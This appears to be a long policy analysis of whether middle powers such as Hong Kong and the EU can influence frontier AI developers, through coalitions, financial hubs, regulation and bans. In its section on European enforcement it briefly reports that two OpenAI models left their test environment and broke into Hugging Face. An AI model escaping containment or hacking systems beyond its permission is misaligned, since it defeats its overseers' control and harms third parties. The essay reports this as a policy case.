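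Chatham House treats pooling resources as one of four options for middle powers. The others are specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, and hedging by using several suppliers. Countries that pool resources could buy computing power together, set the same requirements for AI suppliers and fund joint research. Chatham House thinks this works best when members face a common threat, trust each other and can enforce the group's decisions. The American order that led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide in June 2026, described in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, may have given middle powers a common threat.

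These coalitions are much easier to form than a treaty against superintelligence because each member soon gets something useful, such as cheaper computing. They also require much less of developers. Chatham House sees the main value of pooling as defensive, because it makes individual members harder to isolate or coerce. A joint purchasing agreement could go further by requiring evidence of safety testing. The three small markets in the example at the start of this section got their safeguard this way. Neither Liu nor Chatham House makes safety testing the main purpose of these coalitions.

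The research group Forethought has published a competing strategy, in which democratic middle powers would help the United States stay ahead of China and use America's need for their help as leverage. This would fit their existing alliances. But a country that has promised to help the United States win would be poorly placed to ask it to slow down.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a softer form of joint pressure, with no trade restrictions or penalties. Its supporters, who include Nobel laureates and former heads of government, launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, such as controlling nuclear weapons or copying itself without human permission. According to Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, some supporters expect the lines to become useful later, when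 a crisis makes politicians look for rules they can adopt quickly.

Having text ready makes some sense, since governments in a hurry often use whatever is available. But the governments at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI could not agree even on its scope. A red line is also only useful if someone can tell when a developer has crossed it. The testing institutes could help by turning a red line such as "copies itself without permission" into a test with a pass mark.

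### Why members might leave

The more a coalition asks of its members, the more a superpower gains by persuading one to leave. Leicht makes this objection to the Conjecture and ControlAI plan, which he says offers "great rewards for defection".

Suppose three countries agree to withhold chip supplies until developers accept a safety standard. Taking part costs each country 2, mainly in lost sales, and each gains 3 only if all three stay. If they do, each ends up with 3 − 2 = 1. A superpower then offers one of them a side deal worth 2, perhaps lower tariffs, to leave. That country is better off leaving, because it gives up the gain of 3 but avoids the cost and ends up with 2 instead of 1. The other two still bear the cost but gain nothing, so they end up with −2 each.

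The superpower can break the coalition by making a deal with just one country. After that, it has no reason to offer the others anything, so a country that suspects its partners of negotiating in secret would want to make its own deal first.

The table shows some changes that would make staying the better choice, assuming the other two countries hold firm.

| Change to the agreement | Staying | Leaving |
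|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| The gain from success rises from 3 to 5 | 3 | 2 |
| The cost of taking part falls from 2 to 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| The other members stop trade worth 1.5 to a country that leaves | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each member pays its 2 in advance, with no refund | 1 | 0 |
| Costs and gains recur for three years, but the side deal pays once | 3 | 2 |

The trade penalty is essentially what Trager and colleagues propose. It also applies to countries that never join, which would otherwise benefit from safer AI without giving anything up for it. The looser coalitions have the advantage of requiring less sacrifice from their members, but they may not achieve much as a result.

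Whether the gain is large enough depends on what governments believe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to support a moratorium on superintelligence. A government that fears losing its independence or its population to AI would put the gain far above 5. But Stanford FSI finds that debates about AI sovereignty rarely focus on shared catastrophic threats. Middle powers worry more about depending on foreign companies.

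None of these changes completely protects the coalition from defection, because the superpower can raise its offer. If the gain from success is 5, a side deal worth more than 3 is still enough to make a member leave. The three-year agreement also fails if a government expects the AI race to be over in one year.

A superpower could use threats instead. Suppose it offers no side deal but imposes tariffs worth 2 on one country for as long as that country stays. The country would end up with −1 by staying and 0 by leaving. If all three countries share the loss equally, each loses about 0.67 and still comes out 0.33 ahead, so they can all stay. Sharing the loss is the reason to respond jointly, but it does not help if the superpower can afford to impose the same tariffs on all three.

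Under any of these rules, it matters whether countries trust each other to stay. Even with the trade penalty, a country that expects another to leave would rather leave and get 0.5 than stay and get −2. The treaty could limit this loss by suspending everyone's obligations as soon as membership fell below the level needed to succeed. A loyal member would then get 0 instead of −2. That is still less than 0.5, so for staying to be the better choice, the penalty would also have to be larger, and members would have to keep applying it after the suspension.

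### What a financial hub could add

Hong Kong makes no advanced chips, but a coalition could also apply pressure through finance by refusing stock market listings, bank loans and insurance to developers outside the agreement. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that international agreements are most likely to succeed when their enforcement provisions involve trade and finance.

In the earlier listing example, a developer selling $600 million of shares could avoid Hong Kong's $20 million safety condition by going to an exchange where investors would pay only 2%, or $12 million, less. If that exchange imposed the same condition, the developer would have to list outside the agreement to avoid it. Investors on the best exchange there might pay 10% less. The developer would then raise $540 million, compared with $580 million in Hong Kong after paying for the safeguard, so it would accept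 the condition.

Refusing listings in Hong Kong, Singapore and London would barely affect American developers, because they can raise most of their money at home and New York would probably be outside the agreement. Sovereign wealth funds have more influence, since Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi have all invested in American developers, but a fund that refused to invest could miss out on large profits. Chinese developers depend more on Hong Kong for foreign capital, although they could also list in Shanghai. Financial pressure from the hubs would therefore fall mainly on Chinese companies, and Beijing would have little reason to accept that unless American companies faced something similar.

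A hub could also help to keep a coalition together. In the example above, members would stay if they paid their 2 in advance. A bank in a neutral financial centre could hold these deposits and return them when the agreement ended. If one member left, the other two could each take 1 from its deposit. Members would need to be sure that no superpower could freeze or seize the money. Hong Kong has the banks and legal expertise to hold the deposits, but countries trying to pressure Beijing would be unlikely to keep their money in a Chinese city.

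## The case that outsiders cannot steer frontier development

Anton Leicht thinks people outside the United States and China should stop trying to change what frontier developers build. Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. He takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously and addresses his argument to the safety advocates trying to reduce them.

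### Leicht's argument

Leicht made the full case in January 2026. It has five premises:

1. Rules aimed at foreign developers work best when few people are watching. Mid-level officials can then settle the technical details, and companies get used to complying before anyone powerful objects.
2. AI is now politically prominent, and so is foreign regulation of American technology companies. The American government will therefore resist any foreign rule that seriously burdens its developers.
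3. Trying anyway does harm. Safety advocates in Washington start to look like importers of European regulation, and advocates elsewhere seem willing to sacrifice their own country's interests.
4. Advocates have limited money, staff and credibility, so work on foreign developers comes at the expense of other work.
5. Countries without frontier developers have plenty of useful safety work to do at home, such as defending against misuse, planning for economic disruption and making sure people use AI safely.

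Leicht concludes that advocates in these countries should do the work in their own countries instead. He still wants a few organisations with strong positions to continue as they are, so his advice is mainly about where new money and people should go.

Leicht also accepts that outsiders have some leverage. His June 2025 essay *The Awareness Gap* listed three ways that desperate countries could try to slow AI down: withholding chip-making equipment, passing rules that reduce developers' foreign revenue and, in the most combative cases, sanctioning AI companies or sabotaging data centres. By 2026 he was calling using chip leverage "economically suicidal".

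### Public attention and American resistance

The GDPR, the EU privacy law that Leicht uses as his example of a rule that succeeded early, drew plenty of attention. Members of the European Parliament proposed almost 4,000 amendments, and American companies lobbied hard against it. Public attention also helped the law, because Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about American surveillance made it easier to pass. The American government is readier to retaliate now than it was then, so the first premise would be stronger if it were about retaliation instead of attention.

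The EU also developed its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in public. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), more than a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups commented on it, the American government pushed back, and 46 chief executives asked for a two-year pause in the underlying obligations. The EU published it anyway. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed the safety chapter. Leicht would reply that they signed because it required little of them, and that they will ask Washington for help once it requires more. The EU has not yet ordered a developer to do anything expensive, so this remains untested.

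The best evidence that the United States would resist outside influence is how the federal government treats its own states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study from CSIS, describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. A government that treats states such as California this way is unlikely to be more lenient with the EU. Yet New York's governor signed a frontier AI law that same month, and Illinois followed in 2026.

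CSIS also found that the most demanding state bills failed, while moderate ones that resembled companies' existing practices became law. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, a requirement that went further than the EU's AI Act. This pattern supports Leicht's view that costly rules rarely survive, but it suggests that a rule's cost matters more than whether it comes from abroad.

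Political attention can also make Americans want more regulation. After Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in April 2026, the White House considered making developers prove that such models were safe before release. It settled for a voluntary scheme in which developers let government agencies test models for 30 days before release, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). CBS News reports in *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* that the state's attorney general and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow AI development. These measures don't give foreigners a say, but a foreign government will find it easier to ask for tests or documents that developers already provide at home.

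### Reputation and the work at home

Leicht argues from his own observations, without polls or case studies, that work abroad discredits advocates in the United States. Some of the people CSIS mentions are counterexamples. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher, campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford vice-chaired another and co-wrote the report that California's governor commissioned to guide future laws. European work evidently did not ruin their standing in California. Leicht may well be right about a Republican administration in Washington, which is a harder audience.

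The argument about reputations at home is more persuasive when the request is expensive. A Dutch campaigner who wants the Netherlands to give up ASML's sales for the good of the world will struggle to find allies. A campaigner who asked Hong Kong's banks to buy only from developers with a published safety framework would be asking for a much smaller sacrifice.

The work Leicht prefers is useful. Criminals may attack rich countries whose governments have been slow to prepare, and better defences there could help other countries too. The economic danger is greater for countries that import AI. If AI replaces many workers, the American government can tax the companies that profit, while other governments may lose tax revenue and have no AI companies to tax. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their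 governments and economies.

To do that, they need reliable access to the models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Leicht proposed that a country host a large data centre for a developer, ideally about a gigawatt built within one to two years. In return, the developer would guarantee that country the same models it sells to American customers. The developer would then have a reason to lobby Washington against restricting that country's access. If this worked, an outside jurisdiction would have influenced who gets frontier models, so Leicht's scepticism is mostly about whether outsiders can influence what developers build.

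Whether advocates should switch from steering developers to funding defences depends on how much harm each could prevent. Suppose an organisation can spend its budget on defences that are certain to prevent 10 units of harm, or on an attempt to steer developers that would prevent 1,000 units if it succeeded. Steering is the better choice if its chance of success is above 1%. If the attempt would also damage the organisation's credibility, and that damage is equivalent to 5 units of harm, the chance has to be above 1.5%.

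These numbers are invented, but they show why someone can agree with Leicht about the politics and still reject the conclusion. Someone who thinks frontier AI could kill everyone would replace the 1,000 with a far larger number, and even a tiny chance of success would then be enough to justify the attempt. Better national defences would also do little against a very capable AI that its developer could no longer control. Leicht answers that the economic and strategic problems are also extremely important, and that advocates neglect them.

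The two kinds of work also overlap. A Hong Kong laboratory that tested models in Cantonese would help residents use them safely, and it might find flaws that developers would fix for everyone.

### What California already requires

Leicht concedes that the safety chapter of the EU Code is "a very effective implementation tool", but doubts that the chapter adds enough to California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, to justify the effort that went into it. METR's comparison of the two shows several differences.

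| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Above 10²⁶ operations and, for most duties, $500 million in annual revenue | Above 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions |
| Safety framework | Public, and the developer must follow it | Goes to the AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| Outside evaluators | Optional, but the developer must disclose their role | Required for new models, with exceptions |
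| Time limit for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law is better than the EU Code in some respects. It lets the public read the whole framework, apart from any redactions, and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The EU Code does not cover models that a company uses only internally. AI Frontiers calls this a crucial gap because a developer could lose control of a model before selling it.

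The EU rules cover more developers than California's SB 53. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted only three models above SB 53's compute threshold, all from xAI and OpenAI, and about fifteen more above only the EU's. METR nevertheless describes Google and Anthropic as subject to SB 53. Developers rarely publish their compute figures, so outsiders have to estimate them. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max falls between the two thresholds, so for people worried about Chinese models, the EU rules add more to California's than Leicht's comparison suggests.

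Europe's penalties are also much larger than California's. A developer with a turnover of $30 billion could be fined $900 million in Europe, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

SB 53 also makes it hard to find out whether a developer is complying. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says California has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, but the auditors will check whether a developer followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that California has now set standards for independent AI audits too. SB 53 has already missed one important case, an AI hack involving OpenAI, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the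 first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and SB 1047, called this a mistake.

Leicht's comparison also assumes that California would have passed SB 53 without the EU's example. The privacy lawyer Fine thinks California was following the EU, as it had on privacy law. If so, Leicht should count SB 53 as partly a benefit of European rule-making. CSIS disagrees, pointing out that Joe Biden's 2023 executive order set an influential compute threshold before the EU had finished its law, and that many of the same experts, companies and campaigners then worked on both sides of the Atlantic. If CSIS is right, the EU deserves less credit, but foreigners such as Bengio still helped shape the ideas that became American law.

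### The value of disclosure when enforcement is weak

Henry Papadatos, who wrote the AI Frontiers article, defends the EU Code while admitting that fines may not deter developers and that enforcement depends on political will. When the Code came out in July 2025, he wrote, no company's safety framework fully covered all four of its compulsory risks. Meta's left out loss of control, and Anthropic's did not address manipulation. Developers that sign the Code have to fill such gaps. (Meta refused to sign.)

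Published commitments can be useful even if the regulator does nothing. Researchers can compare companies, employees can point to a written promise that their employer has broken, and a bank in Hong Kong can ask a supplier why its report is less detailed than a competitor's.

Pollution regulation provides some evidence for this. A 1986 American law made factories report their releases of toxic chemicals but did not require them to release less. The economist James Hamilton found that when the first reports were published in 1989, the publicly traded companies named in them lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. Reported releases fell by almost half over the next decade, partly because of other regulations and changes in how factories counted them.

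AI disclosure will probably work less well than chemical disclosure. Investors can compare how many tonnes of a chemical companies report, but AI developers can describe the same danger in different words and test for it in different ways. A 2025 Future of Life Institute index, cited by CSIS, found that only three of seven leading companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Disclosure rules need to specify the tests so that investors can compare companies.

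Forethought answers Leicht differently, arguing that a country's own interests may give it reason to influence what developers build. In its plan, middle powers keep as much economic and military leverage as they can, then use it to ensure that any superintelligence refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. A government could defend that demand to its voters far more easily than a sacrifice for the world's benefit.

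### Sovereign AI

Supporters of sovereign AI usually care more about controlling the AI their own country depends on than about steering foreign developers. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) includes two options that do not require a coalition. A country can specialise in a part of the supply chain that others need, or align with a superpower in the hope of dependable access to its technology.

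A country's right choice depends partly on who gets access to the best American and Chinese models. In *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Leicht argues that a country must pick a patron if the United States and China share these models only with trusted partners. If they sell to anyone, it only needs an industry that earns enough to pay for access. Hong Kong cannot pick its patron, so specialising in finance is the more relevant option.

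Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would pool what needs scale, such as computing power and large training runs, while each keeps control of how it uses the results. Much of the demand would come from public purchasing. EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year, so committing 1% of that would provide €20 billion, twice the maximum public funding for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories". Brookings takes Airbus as its model because a single company was responsible for delivering aircraft and customers placed binding orders early. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had neither advantage and never produced a serious competitor to the American companies.

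Pooling would not make these countries independent. Noetra, the Japanese project that Brookings wants to build on, plans to use about 27,500 chips from Nvidia, an American company. Brookings also expects members to keep using American and Chinese models.

A coalition that wanted its own frontier developer would have to spend far more. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years, including about three million Nvidia chips. Noetra's plan includes less than 1% as many chips, although they are newer. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that he did not expect governments to do it, and that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises Leicht's essay but warns that it could become an argument for doing nothing, because it makes every cheaper plan look pointless.

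Leicht does see a limited use for companies such as Mistral, as a fallback if American models become unavailable. But he warns governments not to force businesses to buy a weaker national model, because that would make those businesses less competitive. He also concedes that a much stronger middle power might one day influence frontier development again. But it would probably have to become an AI leader itself first, so this would not help places like Hong Kong.

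### Hubs that compete by loosening rules

Another worry is that hubs do have influence but use it to lower standards. Suppose two stock exchanges each list five AI developers a year, earn $5 million per developer and require a safety audit. If one exchange drops the audit, it might attract all ten developers and earn $50 million instead of $25 million. The other then drops its audit to win its customers back. Each exchange earns $25 million again, but neither requires an audit.

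American company law developed partly in this way. In the 1890s New Jersey attracted large companies by letting them own shares in one another. When it tightened its rules in 1913, many companies moved to Delaware, which had copied the looser law. In 1974 William Cary, a former head of America's securities regulator, called the result a race to the bottom. Ralph Winter, a law professor, replied that investors pay less for shares in a company with weak legal protections, so managers have a reason to choose good law. Later studies disagree about whether incorporating in Delaware makes companies more valuable.

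Winter's reply is much weaker when applied to AI safety. Shareholders bear the cost of bad company law, but most victims of a dangerous model would not own shares in its developer, so the share price might hardly reflect the risk to them.

Offshore finance shows that a hub can change a larger country's rules. From the late 1950s London let banks take deposits in dollars without following American limits on interest rates. So much business moved there that in 1981 the United States let banks set up lightly regulated international units at home. But large markets can stop such competition. Switzerland and other centres gave up much of their banking secrecy after a 2010 American law threatened a 30% tax on certain payments to banks that hid American customers. By the end of 2018, about 100 jurisdictions were exchanging information on foreigners' accounts.

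Hong Kong's stock exchange has loosened its rules to compete for listings. It refused to make an exception for Alibaba, whose partners wanted to choose most of the board, and the company listed in New York in 2014. Four years later Hong Kong allowed founders of some companies to hold shares with extra votes, and Singapore did the same within months. Hong Kong kept some protections, including a limit of ten votes per share. In 2024 it temporarily lowered the minimum market value for technology companies listing under Chapter 18C, a route open to AI developers.

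Jurisdictions are showing early signs of similar competition over AI training. Japan in 2018 and Singapore in 2021 made it easier to copy copyrighted works for computer analysis, including training AI. Hong Kong's government proposed a copyright exception in 2024, citing similar laws elsewhere. No frontier developer is known to have moved its training because of these laws, so their effect on the frontier has probably been small.

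Hubs can weaken the rules for things companies can move, such as listings, legal headquarters and perhaps training, but not another market's rules for selling there. A developer that lists in Hong Kong without a safety audit still has to comply with the EU's AI Act if it wants European customers.

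## Do foreign rules change the model or only the paperwork?

A developer might comply with the EU's AI Act by retraining a model or by writing a longer report about the same model. Retraining would probably affect users in Hong Kong and Nairobi as well as Paris, while the report might be read only in Brussels. The effect outside the EU depends largely on which part of the product the developer changes.

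| What the developer changes | Example | Cost of confining the change to one market |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | A longer safety report for the regulator | Very low |
| Accounts and access | An age check, or blocking a country | Low |
| Filters around the model | Stopping edits to photographs of real people | Low |
| Fine-tuning | Teaching the model to refuse some requests | Moderate |
| Original training | Leaving out data about pathogens | Very high |

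With an open-weight model, only the last two kinds of change reach everyone who downloads it, because users who run the model themselves can leave out the filters.

### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

The survey by Schwab and colleagues is the most detailed record of what governments outside the United States and China require. It covers the EU as a whole; France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in Europe; Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India and Australia in Asia and the Pacific; Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa; and Canada, Brazil, Chile and Peru in the Americas. It does not cover Hong Kong. The researchers chose places from every region, partly according to the languages they could read.

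Five researchers searched official sources between 8 June and 30 July 2026 for laws, guidelines, strategies and draft bills. A document qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or dealt with risks specific to such models. Rules about losing control of AI, or about AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, always qualified. The researchers left out military rules, court decisions and companies' voluntary promises.

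They found 101 documents that qualified and recorded the provisions in four areas:

- **Systemic risk assessment:** who must look for dangers that could damage a whole sector or society.
- **Evaluation and verification:** who must test a model or system, or check claims about it.
- **Prohibitions and monitoring:** what AI must not do or be used for, and who watches for breaches.
- **Serious incident reporting:** who must tell the authorities after serious harm.

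The dataset has 382 provisions, plus 205 "confirmed absences" where a completed search found nothing. For each provision, it records who has the duty, how binding it is and what happens if someone ignores it. An AI model, Claude Opus, suggested the coding for most records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the results for every jurisdiction.

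Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas. (The survey's conclusion gives fifteen, apparently because that count leaves out the EU law that applies in Germany.) But only 85 provisions, or 22% of the total, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions have none of their own.

The gap is clearest in testing. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, of which six are binding. They conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally obliges a developer to evaluate its model. However, their detailed results also list Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act as a binding evaluation duty that applies to the company that built the model. Even on that reading, only the EU and South Korea have such a duty.

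The non-binding provisions are also vague. Ninety of the 136 let organisations assess themselves, and most name a kind of test without saying what result would count as failure. Only the EU's Code of Practice and a British document mention human uplift testing, which measures how much a model helps people do dangerous things they could not already do.

Of the 127 prohibitions governments have written, 90 ban a use of AI and only 24 ban a capability. A regulator can test for a capability before a model goes on sale, but it can usually punish a banned use only after it happens. More than half of the prohibitions include no method for detecting a breach.

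Incident reporting is weaker still. Of 27 provisions, three set both a deadline and a penalty. Two are European and the third covers Brazil's courts. Outside the EU, no developer is currently required by law to report a serious AI incident.

Most of these rules therefore give developers no reason to change their models. Schwab and colleagues observe that the twenty jurisdictions have mostly already done what Leicht recommends, by regulating how people use AI within their borders.

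### Why the texts are not enough

The survey records what rules require, not what companies do. The researchers learned from their interviews that a rule's strictness does not determine whether it changes behaviour. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Japan's guideline on government purchases of generative AI calls for tests before release and again after a major update. It has no legal force, but a supplier that wants government contracts will follow it.

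Chile's consumer agency published a recommendation on AI transparency that businesses at first resisted. According to another interviewee, chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now tell customers they are AI. The recommendation evidently worked, though a shop can add that notice without the model developer's help.

The EU's high scores also call for some caution. Schwab and colleagues based their four areas partly on the AI Act, so a jurisdiction with different priorities would appear to regulate less than it does. They acknowledge this and warn against generalising from their twenty jurisdictions, which they did not choose at random.

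Hong Kong probably resembles Australia or the Emirates, where the rules with any force come from bodies that already had power over the organisations concerned. The most useful comparison is the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own commercial laws. Its data protection regulations contain two restrictions on the commercial use of AI, the only binding provisions the survey found in the Emirates. Because this financial hub put its binding AI rules in privacy law rather than banking law, Hong Kong's Privacy Commissioner may deserve as much attention as the HKMA.

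### One model with several sets of documents

Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, and M. V. Iradukunda, who writes for the African AI safety group ILINA Program, disagree about how much influence the EU's rules will have outside the EU. Schwab and colleagues summarise both arguments.

In April 2026 Christoph argued that an AI developer can respond to foreign rules by selling the same model everywhere and varying only the documents. It can give Europeans a full risk assessment and tell everyone else much less, at little extra cost, because it has already paid for the expensive part. The GDPR, by contrast, made companies rebuild the systems that collect and store personal data, and after that they saved nothing by keeping a weaker system for other countries. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks may eventually require changing the model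 itself, provided the EU says what it wants early enough.

Iradukunda argued in October 2025 that the safety measures in the EU's Code all apply to the model, not to the products that companies build on it. Making a different model for each market is expensive, so developers that sign the Code will follow it everywhere.

Christoph and Iradukunda disagree less than they seem to, because Christoph's exception covers the models Iradukunda is writing about. They differ over whether the Code will force developers to alter those models. Iradukunda concludes too quickly that it will, because a measure can apply to a model without changing it. If a developer tests a model for knowledge of biological weapons and finds an acceptable level of risk, it can sell the model unchanged. If the risk is too high, the developer has to add protection, but a filter may be enough for a closed model, and the developer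 could use it only in Europe.

Iradukunda's argument is stronger for open-weight models. Users can remove a filter, so a developer that finds dangerous knowledge in a model may have to fine-tune it or change its training data before publishing the weights. Everyone who downloads the model, including people in Hong Kong, then gets the safer version.

Compliance documents can also spread from one jurisdiction to others. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, February 2026) describes a compliance team deciding whether to write a safety report for Europe alone or one that other regulators would accept. Suppose five regulators want reports, and writing a separate one for each costs $2 million, for a total of $10 million. A fuller report in a common format might cost $4 million, plus $0.5 million to adapt it for each of the other four regulators. The total would then be $6 million, so the developer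 would use the common format everywhere. If every regulator insisted on its own template and each adaptation cost $1.8 million, the total would be $11.2 million, and the developer would write separate reports instead.

Christoph therefore wanted the AI Office to publish a standard summary before enforcement began. It would record which version of the model the developer tested, how much access the evaluators had, how they tried to draw out the model's abilities, what statistics they used and which dangers they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge the tests without repeating them. Christoph warned that without a common format, the EU would produce "jurisdiction-specific paperwork".

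Some evidence suggests that the Code has not changed even the public paperwork much. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for German public bodies, covers 39 models, 18 of them from companies that had signed the Code. The signatories disclosed more overall, but almost all their advantage was in explaining how people may use and deploy the models. They were no more open about training data or computing costs. Many signatories sell access through their own servers and need usage policies anyway, so their advantage may have little to do with the Code.

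This comparison doesn't cover what the same companies disclosed before they signed, or documents that go only to the AI Office. But a large improvement in public disclosure about training should have been visible. Developers can also sign only part of the Code, as xAI did when it declined the chapters on transparency and copyright.

### The first months of European enforcement

The EU's rules for developers of general-purpose AI took effect in August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them. Fines now apply to models that went on sale after 2 August 2025, while older models have until August 2027 to comply, according to Jones Day's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

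Other parts of the Act are behind schedule. Gao reports that the EU postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, and for high-risk AI inside regulated products to August 2028. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which national office would be the contact point for enforcement, though the deadline was August 2025. These delays mostly affect companies that use AI or build products with it, while enforcement against GPAI developers started on time.

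The amendments that delayed the high-risk rules weakened the Code in one respect, by removing the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU. As Schwab and colleagues point out, the most detailed safety rules in their survey therefore bind only the developers that sign up to them.

An incident in July showed how little the EU could see. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned about it from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened separate complaints channels for the public and for businesses that build on general-purpose AI models, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

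The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, the earliest confirmed use of its new powers. Such a request can expose a missing document, which the developer will then presumably write. That affects the paperwork, but it is not yet evidence that a developer has changed a model.

A fine would take longer, because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and consider the reply. The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, was €120 million against X in December 2025, two years after it opened the case. The number of fines under the AI Act in its first four months is therefore a poor way to judge it. The power to evaluate a model before release, which Stan describes, is more interesting because the developer can still change the model then.

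Developers have also withheld models from Europe, though the best-known example predates the AI Office's powers. In September 2024 Meta published Llama 3.2, a group of open-weight models, under a licence that denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use the versions that understood images. Meta had complained that European regulation was unpredictable, and it was in a dispute over using Europeans' data for training. It added a clause to the licence rather than making a different model for Europe, and Europeans could still use products that others had built on the models.

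### When governments blocked a chatbot

A ban is a clearer test than a reporting duty because the developer has to act before it can return. In late March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. It cited a data leak, no age check and no legal basis for training on personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April.

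OpenAI made some changes only in Italy, such as asking users to confirm their age. Others covered Europe, including a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. Three days before the service returned, OpenAI also let users worldwide turn off their chat history, which kept those conversations out of training. It did not retrain the existing model. It told the authority that it could not yet correct false statements about people, and offered to delete the information instead.

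Italy probably led OpenAI to introduce the worldwide setting sooner, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons to do so, because businesses did not want their secrets in a training dataset. On 1 March, before Italy acted, OpenAI had already stopped training by default on data that companies sent through its API. Canada's privacy commissioner had also opened an investigation.

Italy's success is surprising because the country was such a small market for OpenAI. When Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, the company said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned, which puts that revenue at about €0.8 million. OpenAI could easily have given that up, but the changes cost little, and every other EU country had the same privacy law and could have issued a similar order.

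South Korea had a similar result with a Chinese developer. In February 2025 DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there after the privacy regulator raised concerns about where users' data went. The app returned in late April with a Korean supplement to its privacy policy and an option for users to refuse some transfers of their data abroad. DeepSeek's weights remained available to download throughout, so the suspension affected the company's own service but not the model.

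The restrictions on Grok, xAI's chatbot, are harder to interpret because many governments acted at once. Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X used Grok to turn photographs of real women, and some children, into sexual images. On 9 January 2026, X limited most image generation on the network to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia followed on 11 January.

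On 14 January X announced that Grok's account on the network would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, for users anywhere. X also said it would stop users from generating such images where they were illegal. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, and Indonesia lifted its own conditionally on 1 February.

Indonesia and Malaysia were not solely responsible for these changes. The limit to subscribers came before either block. India had demanded action on 2 January. Britain's media regulator, which can fine a company 10% of its worldwide revenue, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first to cut off access, which must have added to the pressure, but X would probably have acted without them.

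X described its changes as technical restrictions and location blocks, and did not claim to have retrained the model. Journalists who tested Grok in the following weeks could still get it to make sexualised pictures of people who had not consented. The location block fits what Christoph expects, because it let X switch off a function in countries with stricter laws and leave it on elsewhere.

The EU later banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Gao. A developer might comply by improving its filters in Europe, even if the underlying model could still produce such material.

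### A rule that did reach the weights

China's rules have changed the models themselves, including for users in other countries. Since 2023 the Chinese government has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". When DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, people abroad who ran it on their own computers found that it still avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings or repeated the official line. DeepSeek had trained this behaviour into the model, so every download included it.

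Within weeks Perplexity, an American company, had retrained a copy of R1 to answer such questions and published the result. A safety rule that changed the model's weights could also spread with each copy, and someone could also remove its effect by retraining. China also has far more power over DeepSeek than an outside jurisdiction would, because DeepSeek cannot leave China as easily as it can leave the Korean market.

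### Evidence that would settle the dispute

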